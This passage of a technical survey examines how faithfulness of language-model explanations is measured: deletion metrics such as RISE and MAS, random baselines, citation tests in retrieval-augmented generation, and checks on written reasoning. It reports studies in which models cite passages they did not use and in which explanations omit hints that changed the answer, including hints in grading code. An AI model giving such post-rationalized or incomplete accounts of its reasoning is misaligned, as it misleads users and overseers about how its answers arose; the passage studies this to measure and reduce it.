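When 30% of the attribution is left, about 30% of the score should be left too. This requirement penalizes a method that ranks the needle first but spreads thousands of tiny attributions over the filler. RISE does not penalize that spread.

The first version of the FlashTrace paper gives a different formula, in which *a*ₖ is the share of the attribution already removed. With 20 equal steps, no explanation could score below 0.525 under that formula. Deleting the highest-scored text first removes at least *k*/20 of the attribution by step *k*, so the share removed averages at least 0.525 over the steps, and the score can't be lower than that average. Pan and colleagues report a MAS of 0.128 on HotpotQA, so they must have calculated it another way. *DeltaTrace*, which uses the test they released, describes a comparison with the remaining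 share, as in Walker and colleagues' original definition.

Ablation correlation tests every part of the explanation, including the low-ranked ones. The evaluator deletes many random subsets of the text and, for each altered prompt, adds up the explanation's scores for the remaining parts to predict the model's score. The measure is the rank correlation between these predictions and the model's actual scores. A correlation of 1 means the explanation ranked all the altered prompts correctly.

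### Two hops and two copies

Suppose a prompt has five sentences, A, B, x, y and z, and the last three are irrelevant. The model's score is 1 with the full prompt, and the evaluator deletes one sentence at a time.

If the model needs both A and B, the score drops to 0 as soon as either is deleted. The order A, B, x, y, z therefore has a perfect RISE of 0. The order A, x, y, z, B also has a RISE of 0, even though it ranks the second hop below all the distractors, because deleting B can't lower the score any further once A is gone.

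MAS does worse on this chain. An explanation that gives all its credit to either A or B gets 0, because both the score and the remaining attribution fall to 0 after one deletion. An explanation that splits the credit equally gets 0.1, because after A is deleted the score is 0 but half the attribution remains on B, a gap of 0.5 at one of five steps. MAS therefore rates either half of the chain better than the whole chain, and it penalizes the Shapley values, which are equal here.

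Now suppose that B is a copy of A and that either is enough. Deleting both copies first gives scores of 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, for a RISE of 0.2. Deleting the second copy last gives a RISE of 0.8. Lower is better, so when evidence is repeated, the test favors an explanation that ranks both copies highly.

The table compares an explanation that splits its credit between A and B with one that names only A and ranks B last. The MAS row caps the sum of score and penalty at 1 in each step, as *DeltaTrace* does. The correlations cover all 32 subsets of the five sentences.

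| Measure | Better | Chain: both named | Chain: only A named | Copies: both named | Copies: only A named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | higher | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficiency | lower | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| RISE deletion | lower | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| MAS deletion | lower | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| RISE insertion | higher | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablation correlation | higher | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.58 |

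Deletion tests can fail to reward an explanation for including the complete chain of evidence, even though such chains are the reason for using multi-hop questions. Sufficiency and insertion tests detect when an explanation omits a hop, but not when it omits a second copy of the evidence. Ablation correlation is higher for the complete explanation in both cases, but it never reaches 1 because no set of additive scores fits either case exactly.

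Walker and colleagues suggest subtracting the deletion MAS from the insertion MAS. On the chain, the explanation that names both hops then scores 0.7, and the one that names only A scores 0.2. But Pan and colleagues and *DeltaTrace* report only deletion scores, so a low RISE on HotpotQA or variable tracking is weak evidence that a method found every link.

How badly the test fails depends on whether it scores probabilities or log-probabilities. In the chain from the earlier comparison of scoring rules, the answer has a probability of 0.9 with both passages, 0.1 with one and 1 in 730 with neither. Deleting A causes most of the total drop in probability, but only about a third of the drop in log-probability. In probabilities, RISE is 0.02 when A and B are ranked first and 0.09 when B is ranked last. In log-probabilities, it is 0.13 and 0.53, so the missing hop is easy to see. Pan and colleagues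 describe their target as a joint probability, while *DeltaTrace* describes the released test as summing log-probabilities.

### Choices that move the score

An evaluator can remove the selected tokens, which shortens the prompt and shifts everything after them, or replace them with a placeholder. *DeltaTrace* uses the end-of-sequence token as its placeholder. Hase and colleagues tested five ways of hiding random words from BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models trained to classify text. Substituting the special mask token, or blocking attention to the hidden words, reduced accuracy least. Removing the words lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than the best option, and replacing their numerical representations with zeros lowered it by up to 10.5 points more. The mask token has an advantage in these models because it appeared constantly in their pretraining inputs, but models such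 as Qwen3 and Llama have no such token.

Step size limits what the test can distinguish. Pan and colleagues mask the input in 20 steps of 5%, which is about 51 tokens of a 1,024-token prompt. A method that ranks the tokens of a 20-token needle 1st to 20th gets the same curve as one that ranks them 32nd to 51st. Step size also limits how low RISE can go. *DeltaTrace* records the score of the intact prompt, and *Tracing the Evidence* computes the area with the trapezoidal rule, which gives that first point half weight. With 20 steps, the lowest, and so best, possible RISE is then 0.025. *DeltaTrace* reports 0.0275 for its own method on HotpotQA, so if it computes RISE this way, a better method could improve the score by at most 0.0025.

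Normalization usually sets the score for the intact prompt to 1 and the score for the fully masked prompt to 0. Suppose a model knows Namibia's presidents and gives the right name with probability 0.90 when it sees the passages and 0.85 when it doesn't. Normalization stretches that drop of 0.05 over the whole scale, so the question counts as much as one the model can't answer without the text. *FRInGe* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, keeps an image only if confidence on the original exceeds confidence on a blurred version by more than a millionth. That threshold only prevents division by a number very close to zero. For retrieval and multi-hop questions, requiring that the model fail without the text would be better.

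The released test also prevents the curve from rising by replacing each score with the lowest one so far. Suppose the normalized scores after five deletions are 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 and 0. The score drops after the first deletion but recovers after the second, and the average is 0.38. The adjustment changes the scores to 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which lowers the average to 0.14. A single deletion that temporarily lowers the score can therefore make the whole ranking look good.

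If a method produces negative scores, the evaluator must also decide how to handle them. *DeltaTrace* ranks tokens by their signed scores for RISE, so text opposing the response is deleted last. For MAS, it sets negative scores to zero, so the two results may come from somewhat different deletion orders.

Whether the test detects a missing hop can depend on whether it measures the probability of the answer or of the full response. Suppose a model's reasoning restates both A and B, and deleting either one removes half of the response's normalized log-probability. RISE is then 0.1 with both ranked first and 0.4 with B ranked last, whereas using the answer alone might give 0 for both orders. The full response is the better target for chains in this respect, but using it also improves an explanation's score for finding text that the model merely quoted.

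### Prompts unlike anything in training

By the tenth step of Pan and colleagues' test, placeholders have replaced half of the tokens. Such text is rare in training data, so the output may become less likely because the prompt is strange, regardless of which tokens were replaced.

Hase and colleagues think the usual form of this objection is too weak. For one trained model, they write, there is no doubt that replacing part of the input caused the fall in confidence. Their own objection is about where the new prediction comes from. They imagine a BERT model that learns to classify the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, the evaluator replaces the word with the mask token and compares the two predictions. But the model never saw the mask token during that training, so its response depends largely on its design and random starting weights. The importance score therefore partly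 reflects those factors, although people expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

Their remedy is to add a damaged copy of each training example, with most of its words hidden and the correct label kept. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average on ordinary inputs and rose by up to 22.9 points on damaged ones. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the best explanation found by random search had a comprehensiveness of 55.8 points on ordinary models and 31.6 on the retrained ones. Since the two kinds of model are about equally accurate on ordinary inputs, a large part of the higher score probably came from how ordinary models react to hidden words.

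Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, also treat the mismatch between inputs with deletions and the training data as a major concern, and examine tests that train a new model after the deletions. Few evaluators can retrain a large language model this way, and the explanation would then describe the retrained model instead of the one people use. Hase and colleagues object that the best-known test of this kind can only evaluate large sets of explanations together, so it can't show whether an explanation of a single answer is right.

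Another approach is to fill the gaps with plausible text instead of a placeholder. In Hase and colleagues' comparison, averaging over words suggested by a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option, perhaps because the substitutes carry information of their own.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) offers a version of this test that keeps the attention weights from the intact prompt. The masked tokens lose their content, but the model can't shift attention to other tokens. This could help with repeated facts, because an unread copy can't replace the masked copy that the model had read. However, the masking still puts the model in an internal state that it would never reach by itself.

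The objection is weaker when the evaluator deletes whole passages. A MuSiQue prompt with 19 paragraphs looks much like one with 20, and in the REALHOP audit, removing matched background text rarely changed a correct answer. That finding doesn't extend to a prompt full of placeholders. The fully masked prompt is the most unusual input in the test, and normalized scores use it as their zero point, so it affects even the early part of the curve.

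### Comparing with random deletions

If every damaged prompt is somewhat strange, the evaluator can compare an explanation with random selections of the same size, damaging the prompt in the same way each time. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) keeps the 20% of tokens that a method scores highest, deletes the rest, and measures how much of the prediction survives. In its example, a model rates a film review as positive with a confidence of 0.78. With only the words "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the confidence is 0.72, and with no text it is 0.50. The two words therefore preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the signal. *ICE* then repeats the measurement with 50 random selections. A method's selection that beats 46 of them has a win rate of 92%, compared with 50% by chance.

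One study tested attention weights and gradients on seven models with up to eight billion parameters and four English classification tasks, giving 56 combinations. In 18 of them, about a third, the method did worse on average than random selection. Fourteen of those 18 involved gradients, which often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence.

The headline figure somewhat overstates the finding. Six of the 18 win rates are within three points of 50%, and only two are below 40%, where Basu and Chakraborty's chart starts to label methods "anti-faithful". But even a 50% win rate means that an explanation is no better than a random selection, which the usual scores can fail to show. On short film reviews, a learned surrogate had a sufficiency of 0.62 (higher is better here), yet it significantly beat random selection in only 11% of examples. On longer reviews, a gradient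 method scored lower, at 0.52, but beat random selection in 57%.

Basu and Chakraborty also tried replacing words with words from other examples instead of deleting them. In the most extreme case, attention weights on Llama 3.2 when judging whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. Across 21 combinations on short texts, the median difference was 1.7 points. On long reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rate, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long text does more damage. They recommend reporting both win rates and treating a disagreement between them as real uncertainty.

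Masking tokens in place did much worse than removing them in a small test on GPT-2 with 100 examples. Attention had a win rate of 59.8% when the researchers removed the other tokens and 13.4% when they replaced them with padding. For gradients, the rates were 52.8% and 21.6%. The researchers attribute the gap to degenerate outputs from models that generate text. GPT-2 is a very old model, but evaluators run the RULER tests on models of the same general type, so the result is a reason to check the placeholders in those tests.

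The ranking of methods can also depend on how much text the evaluator keeps. On German reviews with GPT-2, gradients scored higher than attention (54.5% vs. 47.2%) when 10% of the tokens were kept, but attention scored higher (66.6% vs. 42.0%) when half were kept.

Basu and Chakraborty compared each explanation's win rate with its overlap with words that people had marked as reasons. They did this on three models, and the correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value on each. They conclude that faithfulness and plausibility are unrelated, which is a little too strong because a true correlation of around 0.1 could still produce this result with about 500 examples. But a strong correlation is very unlikely, at least for these methods on short texts, which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against using human judgments to test faithfulness.

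None of these tasks involve long documents or several hops, so the rates may not carry over. A random baseline is still needed, especially for chains. If a model needs every hop of a question, its score drops when the evaluator deletes the first gold paragraph. With 20 paragraphs in random order, this happens after an average of six harmless deletions for a two-hop question (a RISE of 0.30) and 3.2 for a four-hop question (a RISE of 0.16). A method could therefore seem to improve on longer chains without ranking paragraphs any better. In the five-sentence example, a random order averages 0.2 on the chain, which equals the best possible score on the two copies.

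Random baselines multiply the number of model runs. With 20 steps and 50 random orders, one prompt takes 1,000 runs, though all the methods can share them. The random selections should also resemble the real ones. Deleting whole sentences damages a prompt differently from deleting 50 scattered tokens, so comparing the two would bring back the problem the baseline is meant to solve.

### Better scores without better explanations

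A search program can raise these scores directly. Hase and colleagues gave each method a budget of 1,000 runs or gradient calculations per explanation. Their random search calculated the metric for randomly drawn selections and kept the best. On sufficiency, it beat LIME, a widely used learned surrogate, in 9 of 10 comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. A more systematic search did better than random search.

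On Evidence Inference, a set of questions about medical trials, the best search found fragments that made ordinary models about 21 points more confident than the full document did. Such a fragment scores very well on sufficiency, but it seems unlikely to describe how the model read the document. Hase and colleagues note that fragments that push a model's confidence to an extreme are easier to find when damaged inputs are unfamiliar to the model. They recommend searching for the best score only on models trained with damaged inputs.

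Walker, Jha and Ewetz (2025), in *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers*, ask why researchers who judge attributions by these metrics don't also use the metrics to generate them. The question is fair if the metric captures everything the researchers want, but a method's score on the metric used to generate its attributions isn't independent support for the method.

A developer could also raise scores by changing the model. If the model were trained to become unsure whenever it sees a placeholder, but to answer ordinary prompts as before, nearly any explanation of those answers would score higher on comprehensiveness. The retraining on damaged inputs lowered comprehensiveness scores while barely changing accuracy. Raw scores are therefore a poor way to compare how well a method explains two models.

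One correction is to divide a method's score by the best score any explanation can reach on the same model. On BoolQ, LIME's comprehensiveness was 52.0 points on ordinary models and 36.3 on retrained ones, while the best search reached 72.8 and 47.8. LIME therefore achieved about 71% of the best score on ordinary models and 76% on retrained ones, which is slightly better despite the lower raw score. For long prompts, finding the best possible score takes a lot of computation, and an incomplete search makes every method look closer to the limit than it is.

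Huang and Chan found a related problem in soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which keep each token with a probability equal to its score to avoid an all-or-nothing choice. A method whose scores average 0.6 keeps about 60 words of a 100-word prompt, while one whose scores average 0.2 keeps about 20. The first method can do better on sufficiency just because it keeps more of the text.

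They correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, which preserves their order. They choose the power so that every method keeps the same expected amount. For example, scores of 0.64 and 0.16 average 0.4, and their square roots, 0.8 and 0.4, average 0.6. After this correction, no method was consistently best on sufficiency in their classification and open-ended writing tests on Llama and Mistral models.

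### Tests that resemble the method

When only one sentence is deleted, comprehensiveness is the drop in probability that leave-one-out uses to score that sentence. If both use the same mask and target, no other method can beat leave-one-out on this test, regardless of how the model used the full prompt. Similarly, AT2's training maximizes something close to ablation correlation, so a high correlation mainly shows that the training worked on new prompts.

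*DeltaTrace* matches the released deletion test more closely than its competitors do, because the method and the test both use end-of-sequence masks and the log-probability of the full response. *DeltaTrace* has the lowest RISE on 10 of 13 tasks with Qwen3-8B, and the shared design may account for some of that lead. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because the method also leads on evidence recovery, which is measured without masking, in the needle and variable-tracking tasks. On the three tasks with several keys, it recovers more evidence than FlashTrace but has a worse RISE.

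A method can resemble the deletion test and still score poorly on it. In Pan and colleagues' comparison on HotpotQA, the perturbation baseline has a RISE of 0.133, four times FlashTrace's 0.033 (lower is better). The baseline masks one sentence at a time and explains only the answer, while the test masks tokens cumulatively and scores the reasoning too. A perturbation method that also explained the reasoning might do much better, so this result is weak evidence about perturbation in general.

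Whether circularity is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who wants to shorten prompts needs to know what happens when text is removed, so a method that predicts this well is good for that purpose. Someone who wants to know what the model used in the original run needs evidence from a different operation than the one that produced the scores. The evaluator can get some of this evidence by computing the scores with one kind of damage and testing them with another. For example, *DeltaTrace* computes its scores with end-of-sequence masks, so the test could remove whole sentences or swap in sentences from another prompt. If a method's lead over other methods then disappears, it probably came from using the same mask for scoring and testing.

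## Testing citations and written reasoning on the same tasks

Most readers see explanations that the model writes itself, such as a citation after a sentence or reasoning steps before the answer, and never see an attribution score. The model generates these explanations one token at a time, as it does the answer, and nothing in that process forces them to describe what the model relied on. Researchers also test these explanations on MuSiQue, HotpotQA and needle tasks, but many of the resulting scores measure only whether the supplied text supports what the model wrote.

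### A correct citation for a remembered answer

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that search for passages and give them to a model along with the question (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). The paper defines a citation as correct if the cited document supports the statement. A faithful citation must be correct, and the document must also have had a causal effect on the statement.

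In an example from Wallat and colleagues, the question asks for the capital of Germany. Document 1 gives Berlin as the capital, and document 2 praises Berlin's nightlife. A model answers "Berlin" and cites document 1. It may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have produced it from memory and then picked a document that agrees, which they call post-rationalization. The output is the same in both cases. A model answering from memory could also cite document 2 because it contains the word "Berlin", but a reader who checks would notice that document 2 doesn't support the answer.

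The answer can also come from a passage the model didn't cite. If two passages name Namibia's second president, for example, a model may copy the name from one and cite the other.

Some citation formats give the model no accurate option. If the prompt requires a citation after every sentence, the model has to attach one even to a fact it remembered. Wallat and colleagues think a faithful model should then cite itself or omit the citation. *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (2025) defines a task in which models may cite their own prior knowledge. This allows an accurate citation, but the model may still name the wrong source.

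### L-CiteEval

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *L-CiteEval*, score citations on 2,080 long prompts from eleven tasks, including HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and a needle test. They split each text into numbered chunks, and the model has to give chunk numbers with each statement. A second model, trained to judge whether one text entails another, then checks the citations:

- Citation recall is the share of statements that the cited chunks, taken together, fully support.
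- Citation precision is the share of cited chunks that are relevant. A chunk counts as irrelevant if the remaining cited chunks still support the statement without it.

The precision formula in the paper's appendix mistakenly counts the irrelevant chunks instead of the relevant ones. Tang and colleagues can't have used it to calculate their results. GPT-4o gave about one citation per needle answer, and removing the only citation leaves nothing to support the statement, so the printed formula would give a precision near 0 rather than the reported 82%.

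The described rule also mishandles repeated evidence, as leave-one-out does. If a model cites two chunks that state the same fact, the rule counts both as irrelevant.

The table shows results for six of the eleven models, all from 2024. Answer scores measure recall of the reference answer on the multi-hop tasks and word overlap with it on the needle task. F1 combines citation precision and recall.

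| Model | Multi-hop answers | Multi-hop citation F1 | Needle answers | Needle citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4 | 56.1 | 96.3 | 82.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.8 | 58.6 | 94.5 | 74.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.4 | 50.7 | 94.6 | 54.2 |
| GLM-4-9B | 78.0 | 45.1 | 88.0 | 47.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.8 | 41.6 | 85.3 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2-57B | 57.5 | 13.6 | 94.2 | 15.8 |

A model can get a low citation score even when it used the text, because it cited the wrong chunk. On the needle task, Qwen2-57B reproduced the needle almost as well as GPT-4o did, so unless it had memorized that needle, it must have found the text in the prompt. It also gave about one citation per answer, but usually to the wrong chunk. These results count against Tang and colleagues' conclusion that open models tend to rely on their own knowledge more than on the text.

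A high score also doesn't show that the model used the chunks it cited. Tang and colleagues remove chunks from the text given to the judge, but the model that answers always has the full text. It would get the same scores if it had answered every question from memory and then found chunks that supported its answers.

The scores also depend on the judge. When GPT-4o replaced the entailment model as judge, GPT-4o's own F1 fell from 56.8 to 32.1 on questions about dialogues but barely changed on the multi-hop tasks. With the same change of judge, Qwen2-57B's multi-hop F1 doubled from 13.6 to 27.5.

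In one experiment on HotpotQA, Tang and colleagues found that the number of correct citations in a response correlated at about 0.75 with the number of cited chunks that the model's attention had picked out. But they measured attention while the model was writing the citation. A model that attends to a chunk in order to cite it would show the same correlation, even if it had not used the chunk for the answer.

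### Planting the answer's words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tried to distinguish whether a cited document supports an answer from whether the model used that document. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to cite its sources, on questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The model answered each question using five retrieved passages. The researchers then took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, usually two to four tokens long, appended it to a different document, and asked the question again. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" at the end of an unrelated text supports nothing, so they took a citation of that text as a sign of post-rationalization.

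The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 55% when the original answer had cited it for something else, and 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it. The paper's abstract reports unfaithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations". That figure is how often the model cited the altered document in the last of these conditions, not the share of its ordinary citations that were unfaithful.

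Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control, the same prompt without the planted words. For a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited, the control is the original prompt, so the rate without planting is zero. With four planted words, the model moved its citation to the altered passage for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 9.1% and 14.8% on two other sets built on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set of web texts. Khan and Bhuyan summarize the Wikipedia results as roughly one in seven, though pooling the three sets gives about one in eight.

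The control matters most for passages that the original answer had already cited for another sentence. After planting, the new answer cited 79% to 90% of these passages somewhere, but those citations could have appeared without the planted words. When only citations attached to the right claim were counted, the planted words accounted for 11% to 20%.

Part of the gap between 57% and 14% may arise because Wallat and colleagues counted only answers in which the planted phrase reappeared. In Khan and Bhuyan's control runs, the chosen words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers, so the same filter would raise their 14% to about 23% at most. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the model and the choice of words.

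What a moved citation shows is also debatable. In one case, Qwen correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model cited the summary instead. The summary already mentioned the Joker, so the added words brought it close to answering the question. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing it could count as obeying the instruction to answer from the passages. Wallat and colleagues likewise say that their test assumes the insertion doesn't change where the model gets its answer. The experiment is good evidence that matching words can attract a citation, but weaker evidence of where the original answer came from.

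Rewarding correct answers doesn't seem to help. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers. None moved its citations significantly less often than the original model, and one moved them slightly more often on the web texts. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, so it could have missed a small improvement.

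### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that produce citations. They ran each question twice, once with a document that answers it ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with a sentence of the same form about something else. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence.

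Many components contributed to the citation, and an important early signal was whether the entity in the question, here Uganda, also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer word was not among the strongest influences, although one would expect it to be if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing may run in parallel with answering and rely on shallow matching.

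The design probably exaggerates the role of matching, because the unhelpful documents were about other entities. Testing the model with a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would show whether it also checks for the relevant fact. The finding also applies only weakly to multi-hop questions. On 6,808 HotpotQA questions, the model cited exactly the required documents 0.1% of the time, and strengthening the same components raised this to 2.4%.

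### A test for a single citation

The evaluator can test whether an answer depends on a cited passage by changing the passage and letting the model answer again. Suppose a model answers the Namibia question with "Hifikepunye Pohamba [7]". The test has five steps:

1. Run the unchanged prompt several times to see how often the answer varies by itself.
2. Remove passage 7, but keep the numbers of the other passages.
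3. Restore passage 7 and remove an uncited passage of about the same length.
4. Restore that passage and replace Pohamba's name in passage 7, including its title, with an invented one.
5. Make the same replacement in every passage.

All five runs need the same citation instructions, because asking for citations can change the answers. In L-CiteEval, Llama-3.1-8B's answer recall on the multi-hop tasks was 68.8 with citations and 55.0 without them.

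| Passage 7 removed | Uncited passage removed | Name changed in passage 7 | Name changed everywhere | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| answer lost | Pohamba | invented name | invented name | the answer depends on passage 7 |
| Pohamba | Pohamba | invented name | invented name | the model follows passage 7 but has another source |
| Pohamba | Pohamba | Pohamba | invented name | another passage supplies the answer |
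| Pohamba | Pohamba | Pohamba | Pohamba | the model answers from memory |
| answer lost | answer lost | any | any | the model is sensitive to any deletion |

The second row shows why the test should alter the fact as well as remove it. An evaluator who only removed passage 7 would conclude that the model didn't need it and might call the citation unfaithful, even though the model changes its answer when the passage changes.

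Altering the fact has its own weakness, because it creates a conflict with the model's memory. If the model still answers "Pohamba" after step 5, it relies on memory when memory and the passage disagree, but it may still have used the passage when they agreed. Abbas and colleagues, whose experiment resembles step 5, exclude questions that contain the value to be changed. They also discard cases where the new answer includes both values or neither.

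For a multi-hop question, the evaluator has to test each citation separately. If the evaluator replaced the first president's name with an invented one, the model would have nobody to look up. A better replacement is someone whose successor is named in another passage, so that a model that follows the chain gives a different and predictable answer.

Removing each retrieved passage in turn can show whether uncited passages also influence the answer. Faizan and Alharthi (2026) did this in *ProvenAI*, using a small Qwen model and ten retrieved passages for a HotpotQA question about whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model's citations passed a check against the gold evidence, but one cited passage had only weak influence, while seven uncited ones counted as influential. This result is less striking than it sounds because the cutoff for "influential" is normally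 the median score for that question, so about half of the passages pass it however small their effects. The score also rises when the model only rewords its answer. They didn't run the removals on the full set of 7,405 questions, so it is unclear how typical this case is.

*SelfCite* (2025) uses probabilities instead of the yes-or-no comparison. It applies measures like comprehensiveness and sufficiency to the cited sentences and uses the result as a reward for training models to cite.

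### Two meanings of "faithful" for written reasoning

Researchers use "faithful" for two different properties of step-by-step reasoning. Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, call a step context-faithful if the supplied text states or logically implies each of its claims. They call reasoning process-faithful if it reflects how the model reached its decision, which is the sense of "faithful" that applies to attribution methods. GRACE measures only context faithfulness.

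Written reasoning can be faithful to the context without accurately describing how the model reached its answer, and the reverse is also possible. A model that remembers Pohamba's name may write "Passage 7 says that Pohamba succeeded Nujoma", which is faithful to the context but doesn't describe where the answer came from. Another model may misread a passage, write down the wrong name and answer accordingly. Its reasoning contradicts the text but accurately shows how it went wrong. Under GRACE, the step "I remember that Pohamba succeeded him" would count as unfaithful even if it accurately described the computation, because bringing in outside knowledge is one of the errors GRACE lists.

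Pham and colleagues collected about 160,000 reasoning traces from ten models. About two thirds of the source questions are multi-hop: 5,562 MuSiQue questions with three or four hops, and 5,000 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA. The other two datasets consist of logic questions from exams. For the multi-hop questions, they sort errors into four categories, which they derived by clustering a language model's comments on tens of thousands of faulty steps:

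- Groundedness violation: no passage supports the claim.
- Contradiction: a passage states the opposite.
- Confusion: the fact is in the text, but the step attaches it to the wrong person or thing.
- Evidence neglect: the step treats information as missing although the text contains it.

Three language models labeled every step, and all three agreed on whether it was faithful 79.2% of the time. For the test set, Pham and colleagues chose 437 traces on which the models disagreed, and pairs of people labeled the 2,044 steps in those traces. The annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.82 on whether a step was faithful and 0.75 on the type of error.

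In the test set, 44.0% of MuSiQue steps and 49.0% of 2WikiMultiHopQA steps were unfaithful. The test set uses traces chosen for being hard to judge, so ordinary reasoning probably has fewer unfaithful steps. Of the multi-hop traces with at least one unfaithful step, 51.6% still reached the correct answer. In some of these traces, the model may have answered from memory or through a shortcut, but the labels can't show whether it did.

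The next table shows how well models detect the unfaithful steps and name the type of error, in F1.

| Model | MuSiQue: detection | MuSiQue: error type | 2WikiMultiHopQA: detection | 2WikiMultiHopQA: error type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5 | 53.5 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.1 | 69.6 | 80.5 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 75.5 | 51.6 | 83.1 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 31.4 | 54.9 | 38.9 |
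| Qwen3-8B, trained on GRACE | 75.7 | 62.0 | 78.9 | 77.2 |

If the detection score is the F1 for unfaithful steps, a program that flagged every step would score about 61 on MuSiQue and 66 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Untrained Qwen3-8B would barely beat that program on MuSiQue and do worse than it on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The comparison is also slightly unfair to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which was one of the three judges. When judges disagree about a step, at least one of them is wrong, so selecting traces with disagreements includes some of this model's own mistakes.

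Pham and colleagues also used a step checker trained on GRACE as a reward. Rewarding only correct answers lowered Qwen3-8B's context faithfulness from 78.3 to 76.1, according to one judge. Adding the step reward raised it to 79.1 and also improved the answers. But the reward favors steps that match the passages, regardless of what the model used to reach its answer, so it could also teach a model to write more convincing justifications for answers it remembered.

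Testing process faithfulness requires changing something and checking whether the written reasoning changes accordingly. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tests an 8-billion-parameter model that forecasts events from news articles. The researchers removed one article at a time and compared the change in the forecast with the change in the written reasoning. Over 1,303 removals, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.215. The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because the researchers measured changes in the reasoning by similarity of wording, which can miss a small but important edit.

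### Guiding explanations with attribution scores

In *Faithfulness Serum*, Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026) test explanations that a model writes after answering. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is C." If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint must have influenced it. They then ask the model for its reasons and count the explanation as faithful if another language model judges that it mentions and relies on the hint.

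Llama-3.1-8B often left the hint out. To change this, Alon and colleagues first run PE-LRP, a relevance propagation method, to score how much each token of the question (including the hint) contributed to the answer. While the model writes its explanation, they add these scores to its attention weights in three middle layers:

> *A*′ᵢ = *A*ᵢ + α*R*ᵢ

Here *A*ᵢ is the attention to token *i*, *R*ᵢ is its relevance between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength. With the α of 0.06 used for Llama, a token with attention 0.01 and relevance 0.5 ends up with attention 0.04. They chose α as the largest value that didn't make the text repetitive.

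The table gives the percentage of Llama's explanations that were faithful, on 1,000 examples per type of hint. The direct question asks for the "true reason" and any hint outside the question.

| Type of hint | Open question | With guidance | Direct question | Direct question with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer obtained by unauthorized access | 8.6 | 15.9 | 48.3 | 62.3 |
| Answer in markup | 3.0 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
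| Someone's opinion | 36.1 | 47.7 | 59.4 | 65.6 |
| Answer in grading code | 2.8 | 10.7 | 24.5 | 25.8 |

Guidance helped in every row, but asking the direct question helped more for three of the four hints. On Qwen2.5-7B, the direct question was much less reliable, and guidance worked better for three of the four hints.

The guided explanation is only as accurate as the attribution behind it. If PE-LRP gives a high score to text that didn't affect the answer, the model will tend to write a fluent explanation around that text, and the reader can't see the error. This is a concern because PE-LRP refines AttnLRP, whose published recovery rates on variable tracking vary widely. Replacing PE-LRP with attention rollout gave smaller gains, which suggests that the quality of the scores matters.

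The gains can't establish that PE-LRP is right, because the main experiments include only cases where the hint changed the answer. A method that always pushed the model to mention the hint would get a perfect score. An evaluator could add cases where the model gives the same answer with and without the hint, and count how often the guided explanation still attributes the answer to the hint. The same check would work on HotpotQA with a planted passage in place of the hint, and would also show whether the guidance helps on prompts much longer than an exam question.

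## Comparing methods and reporting a ranking

*DeltaTrace* reuses the prompts and stored responses that Pan and colleagues released from their FlashTrace experiments, a total of 1,243 examples. Both papers score the same six methods on these examples. All 78 RISE deletion scores that appear in both papers match to within 0.001, but the papers rank the methods differently by evidence recovery on variable tracking and HotpotQA.

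### Two orders for the same six methods

The table gives evidence recovery in percent. The variable-tracking task has three chains of two links. Both papers let an explanation select 10% of the tokens it ranks.

| Method | Variable tracking, Pan and colleagues | Variable tracking, *DeltaTrace* | HotpotQA, Pan and colleagues | HotpotQA, *DeltaTrace* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
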